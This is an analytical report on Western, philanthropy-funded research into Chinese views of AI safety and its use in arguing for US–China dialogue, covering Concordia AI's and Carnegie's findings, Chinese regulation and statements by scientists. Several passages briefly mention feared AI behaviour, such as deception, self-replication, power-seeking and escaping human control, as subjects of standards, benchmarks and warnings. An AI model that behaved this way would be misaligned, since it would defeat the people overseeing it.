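# Philanthropy-funded research on Chinese AI safety views and its use as a case for US–China dialogue

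## The reports, the Chinese word for safety and two kinds of dialogue

Since 2022 Western philanthropies have paid a small number of researchers to study how Chinese scientists, standards bodies and officials think about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China lead the world in developing AI, and each has reason to fear that slowing down would let the other pull ahead. The research bears on whether cooperation between the two governments would be feasible if Chinese scientists and officials fear the same dangers as Western ones.

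The introduction to the Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) states the hopeful view briefly: the Chinese government and AI community know the risks and are working on them, and "International coordination is therefore quite possible." (The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, is separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington.) That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because two governments can fear the same thing and still fail to agree about it, and an official's words about AI safety can mean something else to a foreign reader.

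### Who writes the reports

Two organisations have produced the reports that Western readers know best. Concordia AI (安远AI) is a Beijing social enterprise that advises on AI safety and governance, supports safety researchers in China and promotes international cooperation. Brian Tse founded and runs the group. He was previously an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to a conference profile, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). Concordia's first survey of the field, about 160 pages long, came out in October 2023. In the summary, which a forum user reposted as *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, the group said it aimed to close a gap in international knowledge of Chinese thinking. Tse gave copies to other attendees at the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn. Concordia has continued the series, most recently with a July 2026 edition announced in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

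Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer direct work on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, drawing on Chinese-language sources and fieldwork. According to the project page, *China AI Initiative*, Carnegie staff also bring American and Chinese experts together, and Singer convenes unofficial dialogues between them. Both groups therefore study Chinese opinion and take part in the exchanges that their findings might encourage.

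Philanthropy pays for much of this research. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded Carnegie's research on Chinese AI policy. Concordia AI said in *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its newsletter, that it takes no money from any government or political group, but it did not name its funders.

Both groups concentrate on frontier risk, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The harm can come through misuse, such as using a model to develop a biological weapon, or through loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI's spring update, includes general models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in its scope, along with narrow systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. It excludes weaker models such as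 GPT-3, low-risk narrow systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and autonomous weapons. It also excludes the protection of AI systems themselves against theft and tampering, a distinction that required explaining a difficulty with the Chinese language.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Concordia uses "AI safety" to mean protecting against harm that AI systems might do, by accident or through misuse, and "AI security" to mean protecting the systems from attackers. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) covers both. Chinese officials also use *anquan* for state security, including control over what people publish and read. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville 2024), Sheehan said that when the Chinese Communist Party had talked about *anquan* and AI in the past, it had mostly meant ideological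 security, political stability and control of content.

Senior party leaders have for years used a phrase that Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates as "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable". An engineer in a Western safety laboratory would probably take "safe" to mean that the system does not hurt people, "reliable" that it does not fail in unfamiliar conditions, and "controllable" that a human operator can correct it or switch it off. A national security official could take the same words to mean that foreign powers cannot use the technology against China, that its supply does not depend on a rival's goodwill, and that the state decides what it does. Sheehan judged from the context that the leaders meant something like the official's reading, focused on national security and sovereign control.

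The choice changes what the phrase is evidence for. In the engineer's reading, the danger comes from the machine, the United States faces it too, and each country gains if the other's laboratories test their models more carefully. In the official's reading, the danger comes largely from other states, especially the United States, and the phrase is an argument for Chinese chips and models. A translator who writes only "safe" chooses a reading for everyone who doesn't know Chinese. Sheehan and Concordia both write "safety/security" when a text is ambiguous.

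Context often shows which meaning of *anquan* is intended. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of top party leaders that produces a blueprint for economic and social policy, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan noted that the clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, while a different section briefly mentions content produced by generative AI. He concluded that the party meant large-scale threats to the public, though he could not tell which ones.

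Other cases are harder because Chinese institutions choose their own English wording for their names and texts. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is China's "self-described counterpart" to the government AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its Chinese name means roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before *anquan*. In September 2026 the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing published an article by its deputy director, Xiao Qian, in both English and Chinese. In the English original on the CISS site, Xiao writes that the two countries are converging on "the importance of AI safety and security". The Chinese translation, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), has only 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*). This is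 not a mistranslation, but a reader translating the Chinese back into English would have to guess whether to write "safety" or "security".

### Who makes the rules

Because *anquan* can mean several things, it matters which body used the word and in what kind of document. The party leadership sets the direction. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024), a Concordia staff member presenting its findings, counted party plenum documents among the most authoritative indications of what the leadership thinks. These documents contain goals for ministries to carry out, but no tests that a company could pass or fail.

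China has no single AI law, though scholars have circulated their own drafts since August 2023. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Most of the rules that AI companies face in practice come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content, data and privacy. The CAC has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022, deepfakes since January 2023 and generative AI services since August 2023. Under the generative AI rules, a developer must assess its own service and register it with the authorities. Concordia counted at least 117 registered products by spring 2024. The assessments were about social stability and data security, but Ng argued that regulators could use the same procedure for frontier risk, for instance by requiring developers to check whether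 a model helps people make biological weapons.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) steers research policy and has mostly used non-binding guidance. In September 2021 its expert committee on AI governance published ethical norms that included a call to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Sheehan treats this as the first hint of concern about frontier AI in Chinese policy, but notes that the norms were soft law from one ministry and did not necessarily represent the leadership's view. President Xi Jinping used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which gave them far more political weight but no legal force in China.

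Standards rank below these. The committee TC260 formally belongs to China's national standards administration but works under the CAC's guidance. In September 2024 it released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks and responses. The official English title uses "Safety", although the committee's field is cybersecurity. The framework had reached version 3.0 by September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the 2025 text "is not a binding regulatory document", but that it might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that issues research papers and tests models, has a still lower formal rank. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, by Jeffrey Ding in the translation newsletter ChinAI, describes an invitation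 to Chinese companies to register for the first round of 2026. Several former CAICT leaders have gone on to government posts, so its papers are a useful sign of what officials hear.

Laws are the most binding of these documents, followed by CAC regulations, voluntary standards and expert papers. Party documents stand outside this ranking as statements of political will. The ranking is less strict in practice. TC260's February 2024 technical document on generative AI was formally voluntary, but according to Ng it largely determined the content of the compulsory self-assessments. It called for developers to draw at least 4,000 samples from their training data and show that 96% were acceptable. It also listed deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks, but included no tests for them. Companies seeking registration therefore had a strong incentive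 to meet the numerical requirement but little incentive to address the long-term risks.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the framework's first revision, describes the CAC as in no hurry to write new binding rules after the generative AI measures and as keeping its influence through TC260 instead. But in April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies did issue a binding regulation on AI companions, which forbids virtual partners for minors. For autonomous AI agents, where loss of control is a more obvious worry, TC260 published a report proposing eight new standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers both.

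There are two more reasons for caution in treating the rules as evidence. Sheehan told Colville that Chinese regulators tend to write extensive rules and then enforce them selectively. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) also finds that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", and counts eight ministries, agencies and armed services with a stake in the subject, besides networks such as CnAISDA. It describes similar bureaucratic complexity in Washington.

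### Official and unofficial dialogue

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, or official dialogue. Track 2, or unofficial dialogue, brings together scholars, scientists and former officials who do not speak for their governments. *Topics for Track IIs*, by the US think tank IAPS, defines Track 2 as informal contact between private citizens or groups. Track 1.5 meetings are unofficial but include some serving officials.

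The two governments have held little official dialogue on AI. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi endorsed a dialogue on 15 November 2023, and the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, rather than the agencies that write China's AI rules, led the Chinese side, with the CAC, MOST and others in support. It adds that Beijing seemed to treat the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, which approached AI as a matter of national security and technology governance.

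No second round followed. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that it could begin within four to eight weeks, as Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* noted at the time. In early September Xiao was still describing the talks as upcoming.

Unofficial meetings have been more frequent, but few have dealt with frontier risk. Concordia found eight AI-focused Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries from 2022 to spring 2024, and two were mainly about frontier risk. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts. The best-known exception is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in October 2023. Chinese and Western computer scientists signed joint statements there on dangers including loss of control and human extinction.

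Such a statement commits no government, but participants can try out ideas before their governments have a position. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run a long dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security, and in *From Geneva* (2026) it credits that dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". A writer for China-US Focus recommends unofficial channels because official talks tend to stall on American technology sanctions. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that governments take up the testing of models for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from non-state groups, while Track 2 takes up newer approaches to safety. IAPS notes a risk even in private meetings, since participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems.

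### Four positions

Readers of the same documents have come to four broad conclusions, and some writers hold more than one. The first is that China's concern about AI safety is real and rising. Tse, in a *Time* op-ed that Concordia excerpted as *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, rejects the idea that China does not care about AI safety, and Sheehan wrote in 2024 of "mounting evidence" that it shares Western concern about extreme risks. The second is that "safety" in China mainly means political control. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) argues that this is the party-state's first priority under that name, and that its standards are far from what Western developers mean by the word. The third is that the concern is largely a bargaining position, which helps Beijing keep its place in international rule-making and press for relief from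 US limits on chip sales. Sheehan raised a version of this doubt when he asked whether China's signature on the UK summit declaration showed "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering". The fourth is that talking is useful but binding limits are out of reach. Sheehan's policy conclusions come close to this view. He called binding agreements on frontier AI "a long shot" but saw room for narrow technical exchanges, citing the American decision during the Cold War to share with the Soviet Union technology that prevents accidental nuclear detonations.

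## Concordia AI's case that China takes AI safety seriously

Concordia AI has probably assembled the largest public body of evidence for the view that China's concern about AI safety is real. Its series *The State of AI Safety in China* began with a long survey in October 2023, followed by a 107-slide update in May 2024 and new editions in 2025 and July 2026. The latest edition came with an interactive website. In early 2025 the group also published a review of 2024 in its newsletter, with newer figures.

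The group writes largely for foreign readers. By May 2024 its staff had briefed more than a dozen organisations on the first edition, including Brookings, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. On the Carnegie Council podcast that month, co-author Kwan Yee Ng described the views the series had to counter. After ChatGPT came out, she said, some influential voices described AI as a zero-sum contest between China and the West and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. In response, she asked how much China cares and whether it will take any meaningful action. A speech can help answer the first question, but the second depends on rules, tests and funding.

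### Five kinds of evidence

The series covers five areas. For domestic governance, Concordia collects party documents, regulations, standards, local policies and calls for research funding. For international governance, it looks at what China has signed or co-sponsored and the dialogues it has joined. The section on technical research draws on a database of papers, the section on expert views draws on speeches, articles and joint statements, and the section on company practice draws on technical reports, industry association projects and public promises.

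The first two editions also covered public opinion, the area where Concordia AI had least confidence in its material. The only new poll in the spring 2024 edition came from *The Paper*, a state-backed news outlet. In it, 63% of respondents thought AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. However, more than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and Concordia AI noted that it was unclear what the question meant by "loss of control".

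Concordia AI's early findings on governance were modest. Seven months after the first edition, it reported no new binding rules on frontier AI. It wrote that top leaders were promoting faster development and stronger safety/security "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". The government's annual work report that spring did not mention large models. When Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory, the only reference to safety in the public materials was a brief one on an academy slide. However, the national science foundation had invited its first applications for work on value alignment, which means making a model's behaviour fit human values. One of its calls, worth only 3 million yuan (about $400,000) in all, gave two of six research topics to alignment and safety testing.

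By the end of 2024, the Third Plenum had put AI oversight among the party's goals, but the binding rules had changed much less. Concordia AI counted 302 registered generative AI products, up from at least 117 in the spring. It described a registration process in which regulators test a model before release, still for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. According to Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the latest edition of Concordia's report finds that the spread of AI agents has shifted official concern from the content AI systems produce to the actions they can take.

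Company practice is the weakest area, and Concordia has acknowledged this. The spring 2024 edition called companies' internal ethics work "largely a black box". Concordia reported a claim by a senior executive at Ant Group, the payments company, that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics, but said outsiders could not verify it. DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model named alignment with human values as the company's ultimate aim but reported no tests against a safety benchmark.

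In its review of 2024, Concordia AI stopped trying to compare safety practices because companies disclosed too little. It covered public commitments, association projects and the opinions of company leaders instead. The change was reasonable, but a reader who compares the 2023 section with the later one is comparing firms' practices with their promises.

### Counting the papers

Tse and Thorbecke both cite the growth in Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, as counted by Concordia. Its staff, helped by outside affiliates, collect papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. They include only papers on frontier models, which mostly means large general models or AI for scientific research. Concordia sorts the papers into categories adapted from the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks: alignment, robustness (how well a system withstands attack or unfamiliar conditions),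 monitoring (testing for dangerous abilities, or explaining what happens inside a model) and systemic safety (wider problems such as cyberattacks and deepfakes).

Concordia AI acknowledges that counting only papers on frontier models leaves out many relevant papers on smaller ones. This especially affects interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's inner workings, because researchers in that field often use small models. The count therefore probably understates Chinese safety work as a whole, though it is a better measure of work on the newest systems.

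The spring 2024 edition found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before. Concordia AI reported 18 a month for all of 2024, compared with about 7 in 2023. It added that the rate had held steady through the year, so interest might have levelled off after the steep rise that followed ChatGPT. In August 2025 Tse wrote that the volume of frontier safety papers had more than doubled over the past year. Thorbecke reports that the 2026 edition found monthly output rose roughly 60% from June 2025 to April 2026.

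These figures are only loosely consistent. If Tse was comparing the year to mid-2025 with the year before, the spring 2024 numbers imply an average of ten or eleven papers a month in the earlier year. Doubling that gives more than twenty a month, above the average of 18 for calendar 2024, so either growth resumed in early 2025 or Concordia's searches became more thorough. A further 60% would bring the total above thirty a month, but Thorbecke's wording does not make clear whether output rose by that much within the eleven months or averaged that much more than in the previous year. Neither writer gives the inclusion rules next to the percentage, and the wording of those rules had already changed slightly by the end of 2024, from papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors to papers by Chinese institutions.

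The definition of a "key research group" changed more clearly. The first edition listed 13 groups and the second listed 11, because Concordia had made its criteria stricter. A group now needed at least one researcher listed among the last two or three authors, where whoever guided the work usually appears, on at least three frontier safety papers. Concordia removed five groups from the old list, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four.

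By December 2024 the number of groups had reached 24. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers were making frontier safety a main focus, since the count had doubled while the rate of new papers stayed level. However, the spring list drew on about 13 months of papers, and by December the database covered about 20 months. If Concordia applied the three-paper rule to the whole database, some groups would have qualified only because they had more time to publish.

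To judge quality, Concordia checked whether each group's senior researchers had won or been shortlisted for best-paper prizes at leading conferences, or appeared in a Stanford list of the most cited scientists. Eight of the 11 groups had at least one such person. Concordia calls these measures incomplete and lagging. They also reflect earlier work on any subject, so they suggest that able researchers had taken up safety but are weak evidence of the quality of the safety papers. Some of the groups are also weaker evidence of concern within China, since Microsoft Research Asia is part of an American company and ByteDance's entry rested on work by researchers in the United States.

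The contents of the papers are better evidence than their number. Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench tests models with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware and attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Someone who cared only about political content would have little reason to write those tests. Papers on alignment, the largest category, are more ambiguous evidence, because the technique most laboratories use for it, training a model on human ratings of its answers, also makes a chatbot more useful and easier to sell. Another Shanghai benchmark, FLAMES, scores models on Chinese values such as harmony as well as on ordinary harmlessness.

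### Growth compared with what?

The number of safety papers has risen, but the database has no figure for all Chinese papers on large models, so it can't show whether safety papers' share of Chinese AI research rose, held steady or fell. That research has grown overall. Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research* summarises a study by Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research-data company Digital Science, who found that China's AI research output had passed that of the United States, the European Union and Britain combined. Papers on large models must have multiplied everywhere after ChatGPT, and safety papers would have too, even if no one had become more worried.

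Concordia did give totals in one place, its review of 2024, which counted forums at three large conferences supported by central ministries. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the most important AI conference of the three, 15 of 107 forums dealt with safety or governance, up from 10 of 133 the year before, or from about 8% to 14%. The Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing had none in either year, out of six AI forums and then seven. The World Internet Conference went from none of one to two of four, but those numbers are too small to mean much. These results are less dramatic than the paper count but more informative. Concordia ran one of the Shanghai forums itself, so it had a small influence on what it was measuring.

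Safety reporting can look much more common when counted by developer than by release. Thorbecke reports from the 2026 edition that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with at least one release in the past year. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* covers a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found such results for 31 of 857 releases by nine developers since 2021. Both figures could be right, because the first counts a developer even if it published results for only one of its releases.

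Funding also affects the paper count, but it biases the count in the other direction. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main constraint on Chinese safety work is money rather than ideology. Chinese law puts charities under the party's leadership and makes it hard for foreign donors to fund local groups, so independent safety organisations have almost no money. Most of the work happens in universities and state-backed institutes that also do other work. Shanghai AI Lab, which also builds its own models, accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database. If ChinaTalk is right, graduates who worry about AI have few places to work on safety full time, so the number of papers would understate private concern. The funding shortage also ties much of the research to institutions whose priorities the state can change.

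### What experts say, and what they can say

Concordia's first edition traced expert concern to 2016, when a few leading scientists publicly expressed worries about advanced AI. More did so after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. In 2023, AI safety became a common topic at Chinese conferences, and several Chinese experts signed open letters on frontier AI from two American organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

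Concordia's spring 2024 edition pointed to warnings published where party officials would read them. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had lectured Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, published two articles in newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's publicity department. He mentioned the risk that artificial general intelligence, or AI able to match people across most tasks, could lead to human extinction. The investor Kai-Fu Lee and two other prominent figures said that companies should devote a minimum share of staff or money, between 10% and 20%, to safety. By the end of the year, the state news agency Xinhua had carried an article on AI agents that might deceive people and escape control, and the head of the start-up Baichuan had compared general AI to nuclear bombs for its potential to cause extinction.

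Concordia AI chose its expert sources for their prominence and influence on policy. It acknowledged that other experts hold different views, but said it lacked the data and space to cover anyone who had not voiced concern. Its selection can therefore show that some Chinese experts in senior posts are worried, but not what proportion of Chinese experts agree with them. Concordia's newsletter has also covered a less worried view: *AI Safety in China #24* described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the possibility of losing control of general AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

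Political limits on speech make public statements harder to interpret. The China Media Project describes a set of sample safety questions for chatbots that a key body in drafting China's AI standards helped write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research as a possible form of "terrorism and extremism". Professors and executives in China publish under authorities who hold these views, and will know roughly which remarks are dangerous.

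Political pressure could distort the record in either direction. Praising safety became easy after the Third Plenum, and some of that praise may only show loyalty. A scientist who thinks the state itself is pushing AI too fast has reason to keep quiet or speak indirectly, so the public record may also understate concern. The early statements are more convincing because there was no party line on runaway AI to repeat in 2016, and the 2023 signatories signed foreign letters before the leadership had taken a clear position. The record lacks open disputes in which a Chinese expert criticises a ministry for neglecting frontier risk and the ministry answers. In the United States, much of the evidence about official attitudes comes from such disputes.

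### From concern to cooperation

Ng's opening remarks on the Carnegie Council podcast are more cautious than the programme's hopeful introduction, since she treats the willingness to act as an open question. In the spring 2024 edition, Concordia AI took three actions by China as a sign that the major powers' views on AI safety were converging. China had signed the declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit, issued a joint statement on AI with France and agreed to talks with the United States.

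Its proposals were fairly modest: joint work on safety standards and tests, exchanges of ideas about domestic rules, academic collaboration with more international funding, and wider sharing of AI's benefits, such as by covering neglected languages in new models. None would require either country to slow down. The first edition had also warned that cooperation would depend on choosing the right forum, because China clearly preferred to discuss AI under the United Nations.

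Tse's *Time* op-ed argues more sharply against a belief he thinks pervades American policy and technology circles, that China doesn't care about AI safety and so regulation at home would only help Beijing win. A cached copy on the *TIME* page of Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, dates the op-ed to 13 August 2025 and preserves its links, two of which lead to Concordia's own 2025 edition. As evidence that China does care, Tse says that Xi had chaired a Politburo study session that warned of "unprecedented" risks, the national emergency plan listed AI safety beside pandemics and cyberattacks, and regulators had removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. He adds that China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years together. He argues that this evidence removes America's excuse for recklessness and that the failure to hold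 a second round of official talks was a missed opportunity.

Tse's argument works best as a rebuttal to the claim that China ignores AI safety altogether. A few of his examples are enough to disprove that claim, and he doesn't have to show that Beijing's motives match Washington's. But many Americans who want to race fear what the Chinese government would do if it had the more powerful AI system, and they would still fear this if China developed that system carefully.

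The number of new standards is weaker evidence about frontier risk than it looks. Concordia AI's own *AI Safety in China #21* reported in 2025 that the final versions of China's first national AI security standards covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks. A large number of new standards is therefore a sign of regulatory energy, but readers have to check each one to learn whether it deals with dangerous capabilities. The Politburo session and the emergency plan are stronger evidence because they come from the top of the system and place AI among threats to the whole public.

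Tse also quotes Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of China's seven top leaders, who told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) presented the speech as a warning against unchecked global competition, and Ding did call for learning from the UN's record on nuclear security and biosafety. But the metaphor also implies that good brakes let a driver go faster, which Tse accepts when he writes that speed requires control. Ding's remark is consistent with China wanting both safe AI and the lead in AI, as many in Washington want for the United States.

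In November 2024, Xi and Biden jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, which is the best evidence that shared concern can lead to agreement. Concordia AI counted this as a concrete result within a year of the decision to open official talks. The agreement was narrow and required neither side to give up anything it wanted to do.

Other readers have drawn different conclusions from the later editions. Thorbecke concludes from the 2026 edition that China doesn't need convincing that the risks are serious, and that the difficulty is persuading its officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. She would settle for each side understanding what the other fears and what it is doing about it. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a forum post on how AI treaties might fail, cites the 2025 edition on enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry to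 support its view that Chinese regulators commonly serve political or industry interests instead of their stated goals. A reader could accept nearly all of Concordia's account of Chinese concern and still doubt that Beijing would enforce a deal on itself.

Concordia's case faced a harder test in autumn 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, called on laboratories to slow frontier development and the state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit". In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at a consultancy, argues that China does take AI risk seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. That position leaves room for the modest exchanges on Concordia's list but very little for limits on development.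 Schaefer thinks a major security incident might persuade Beijing to restrict the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Judging by its conduct during Covid-19, she expects that it would then close itself off and keep what had happened secret.

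## The Carnegie Endowment's case that Chinese concern is growing

Concordia AI's evidence is stronger on what Chinese experts think than on whether officials will act on those views. Before writing about frontier risk, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment published two long papers on how China had made its existing AI rules. He found that scholars, journalists and companies had influenced those rules more than most foreign readers assumed. If people outside government regularly shape Chinese regulation, a senior scientist's warning about runaway AI is evidence about future policy as well as about that scientist's opinion.

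### How ideas reach the rules

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) found no sign that Xi Jinping had personally decided China's AI rules, though foreign observers often assume he decides every important policy. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields but had not done so for the AI rules. The rules also lacked the hard line on difficult trade-offs that Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions. Sheehan agrees that Xi has personally decided some policies, including the Covid-19 lockdowns. In Sheehan's account, Xi sets the direction and other people work out the details, but nobody adopts a policy that contradicts Xi's stated wishes.

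Sheehan's model of this process, the "policy funnel", has four layers. First, something changes in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. Xi's priorities and party ideology then determine whether the change counts as a problem and what kind. In the third layer, the "world of ideas", think-tank scholars, scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue about what to do. Finally, ministries and party bodies turn some of their proposals into regulations. Sheehan warns that real cases move back and forth between these layers. He also found the debate over AI unusually open for China, perhaps because the subject was technical and new, and ministries did not yet have interests to defend.

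Sheehan's best-documented case concerns food-delivery riders. The two companies that dominate the industry, Meituan and Ele.me, used algorithms to set delivery times and pay, and competition between them pushed both down. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation, drawing on sociologists' years of surveys, of riders who ran red lights to meet the deadlines, some of whom died. The article went viral. Within a year the CAC had added a protection for workers scheduled by algorithm to its draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which it had conceived mainly to control what news people see. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, that the article and the outcry had prompted the provision. When riders themselves went on strike, however, police often detained the leaders.

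Companies can also influence the wording of a rule. In 2020 regulators were preparing to act against deepfakes, and the technology group Tencent had reason to fear that they would stifle a new industry. Its research institute published a report proposing "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for all AI-generated media. Chinese state media had never used the term before. The CAC adopted it in the draft regulation of January 2022, although Sheehan could not establish how it had reached the drafters. Tencent may have regretted proposing the term, because regulators also used the report's broad definition and covered AI-generated text and image editing as well as face swaps.

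Outsiders have this influence partly because the CAC knows how to control online content but has less expertise in the law and technology of AI. It may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to draft passages. In 2019, at the CAC's direction, an industry alliance led in practice by the think tank CAICT set up a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The committee wrote model pledges and technical requirements that previewed the later rules. In September 2023 the alliance founded a committee on AI *anquan*, which Sheehan takes to mean both safety and security here, led by the same CAICT director as the first. The alliance also published the companies' safety commitments of December 2024. If frontier risk follows the same route as deepfakes, early versions of the rules may come from the new committee.

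The two cases support a narrower claim than frontier safety advocates would like. In both, the party was worried about online content before any outsider intervened, and the outsiders then added a provision or changed a term. Sheehan's 2023 list of the motives behind the rules puts information control first, then AI's social and economic effects, then China's ambition to lead the industry, and it does not include frontier risk. The riders' case also involved a public scandal, and the CAC responds quickly to public anger because it monitors online discussion. A scientist who warns about a future loss of control cannot point to injuries like the riders'. On this evidence, Chinese experts have the most influence when the leadership has already named a problem and left its details open. Carnegie's case therefore depends largely on whether the leadership has named frontier risk.

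### The scientists

Sheehan wrote in his August 2024 article that for most of the previous five years, nobody could tell whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the Western fear of extreme risks. He dates the change among scientists to about 2020.

Sheehan's main early example is a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence by Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory, and his colleagues. They considered an intelligence explosion, in which a system improves itself repeatedly until it far surpasses human thinking. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan acknowledges that the argument was not new, but cites it because Gao sat on high-level government advisory bodies and was then the only scientist to have lectured the Politburo on AI, which he did in 2018.

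Next, the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms called for human control over AI. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee that produced them. The call had little immediate effect on regulation. The binding rules that China introduced over the following year required companies to evaluate the "safety/security" of their algorithms, but the evaluations were meant to prevent politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights, not the risks discussed in Gao's paper. Sheehan concludes that extreme risks were still marginal in Chinese policy debate at this stage.

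He found much more evidence after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of AI held a full-day forum on frontier safety with leading Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao, who had mentioned the subject in talks since about 2020, began to raise it more often and more urgently. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. After a long career in the United States, he returned in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua, where he founded an elite undergraduate course whose graduates have started several leading AI companies.

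In October 2023 Yao and Xue joined the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in writing *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*. They warned that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction and asked large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao also signed the joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. He was just as blunt in China, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, where he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

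Sheehan argues that such remarks should be taken seriously as signs of policy because Chinese academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on new policies. Technology executives dominate the AI debate in the United States, he argues, but Chinese executives have less desire and less freedom to do so. Xue is the clearest link between the scientists' warnings and the policymaking process that Sheehan described in his earlier papers. He appears in those papers among the notable scholars in the debate on regulation, he chaired the ministry's committee, and he signed the warning about extinction.

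There is little direct evidence of what the leaders took from these scientists. When the China Media Project asked Sheehan how party leaders understand AI, he replied that "we don't really know" and suggested looking at whom they listen to. His example was Yao, who had received a personal letter from Xi. Sheehan said Xi congratulated Yao in the letter on twenty years of work in China, which shows Yao's standing but not whether Xi shares his fears.

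The scientists also disagree about how urgent the matter is. At the Shanghai conference where Yao spoke of elimination, Gao described general AI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the new head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, wanted research to shift towards safety at once. Gao, who has the best-documented access to the Politburo, seemed less alarmed that summer than some of his peers, and a leader who listened to him could have concluded that there was time.

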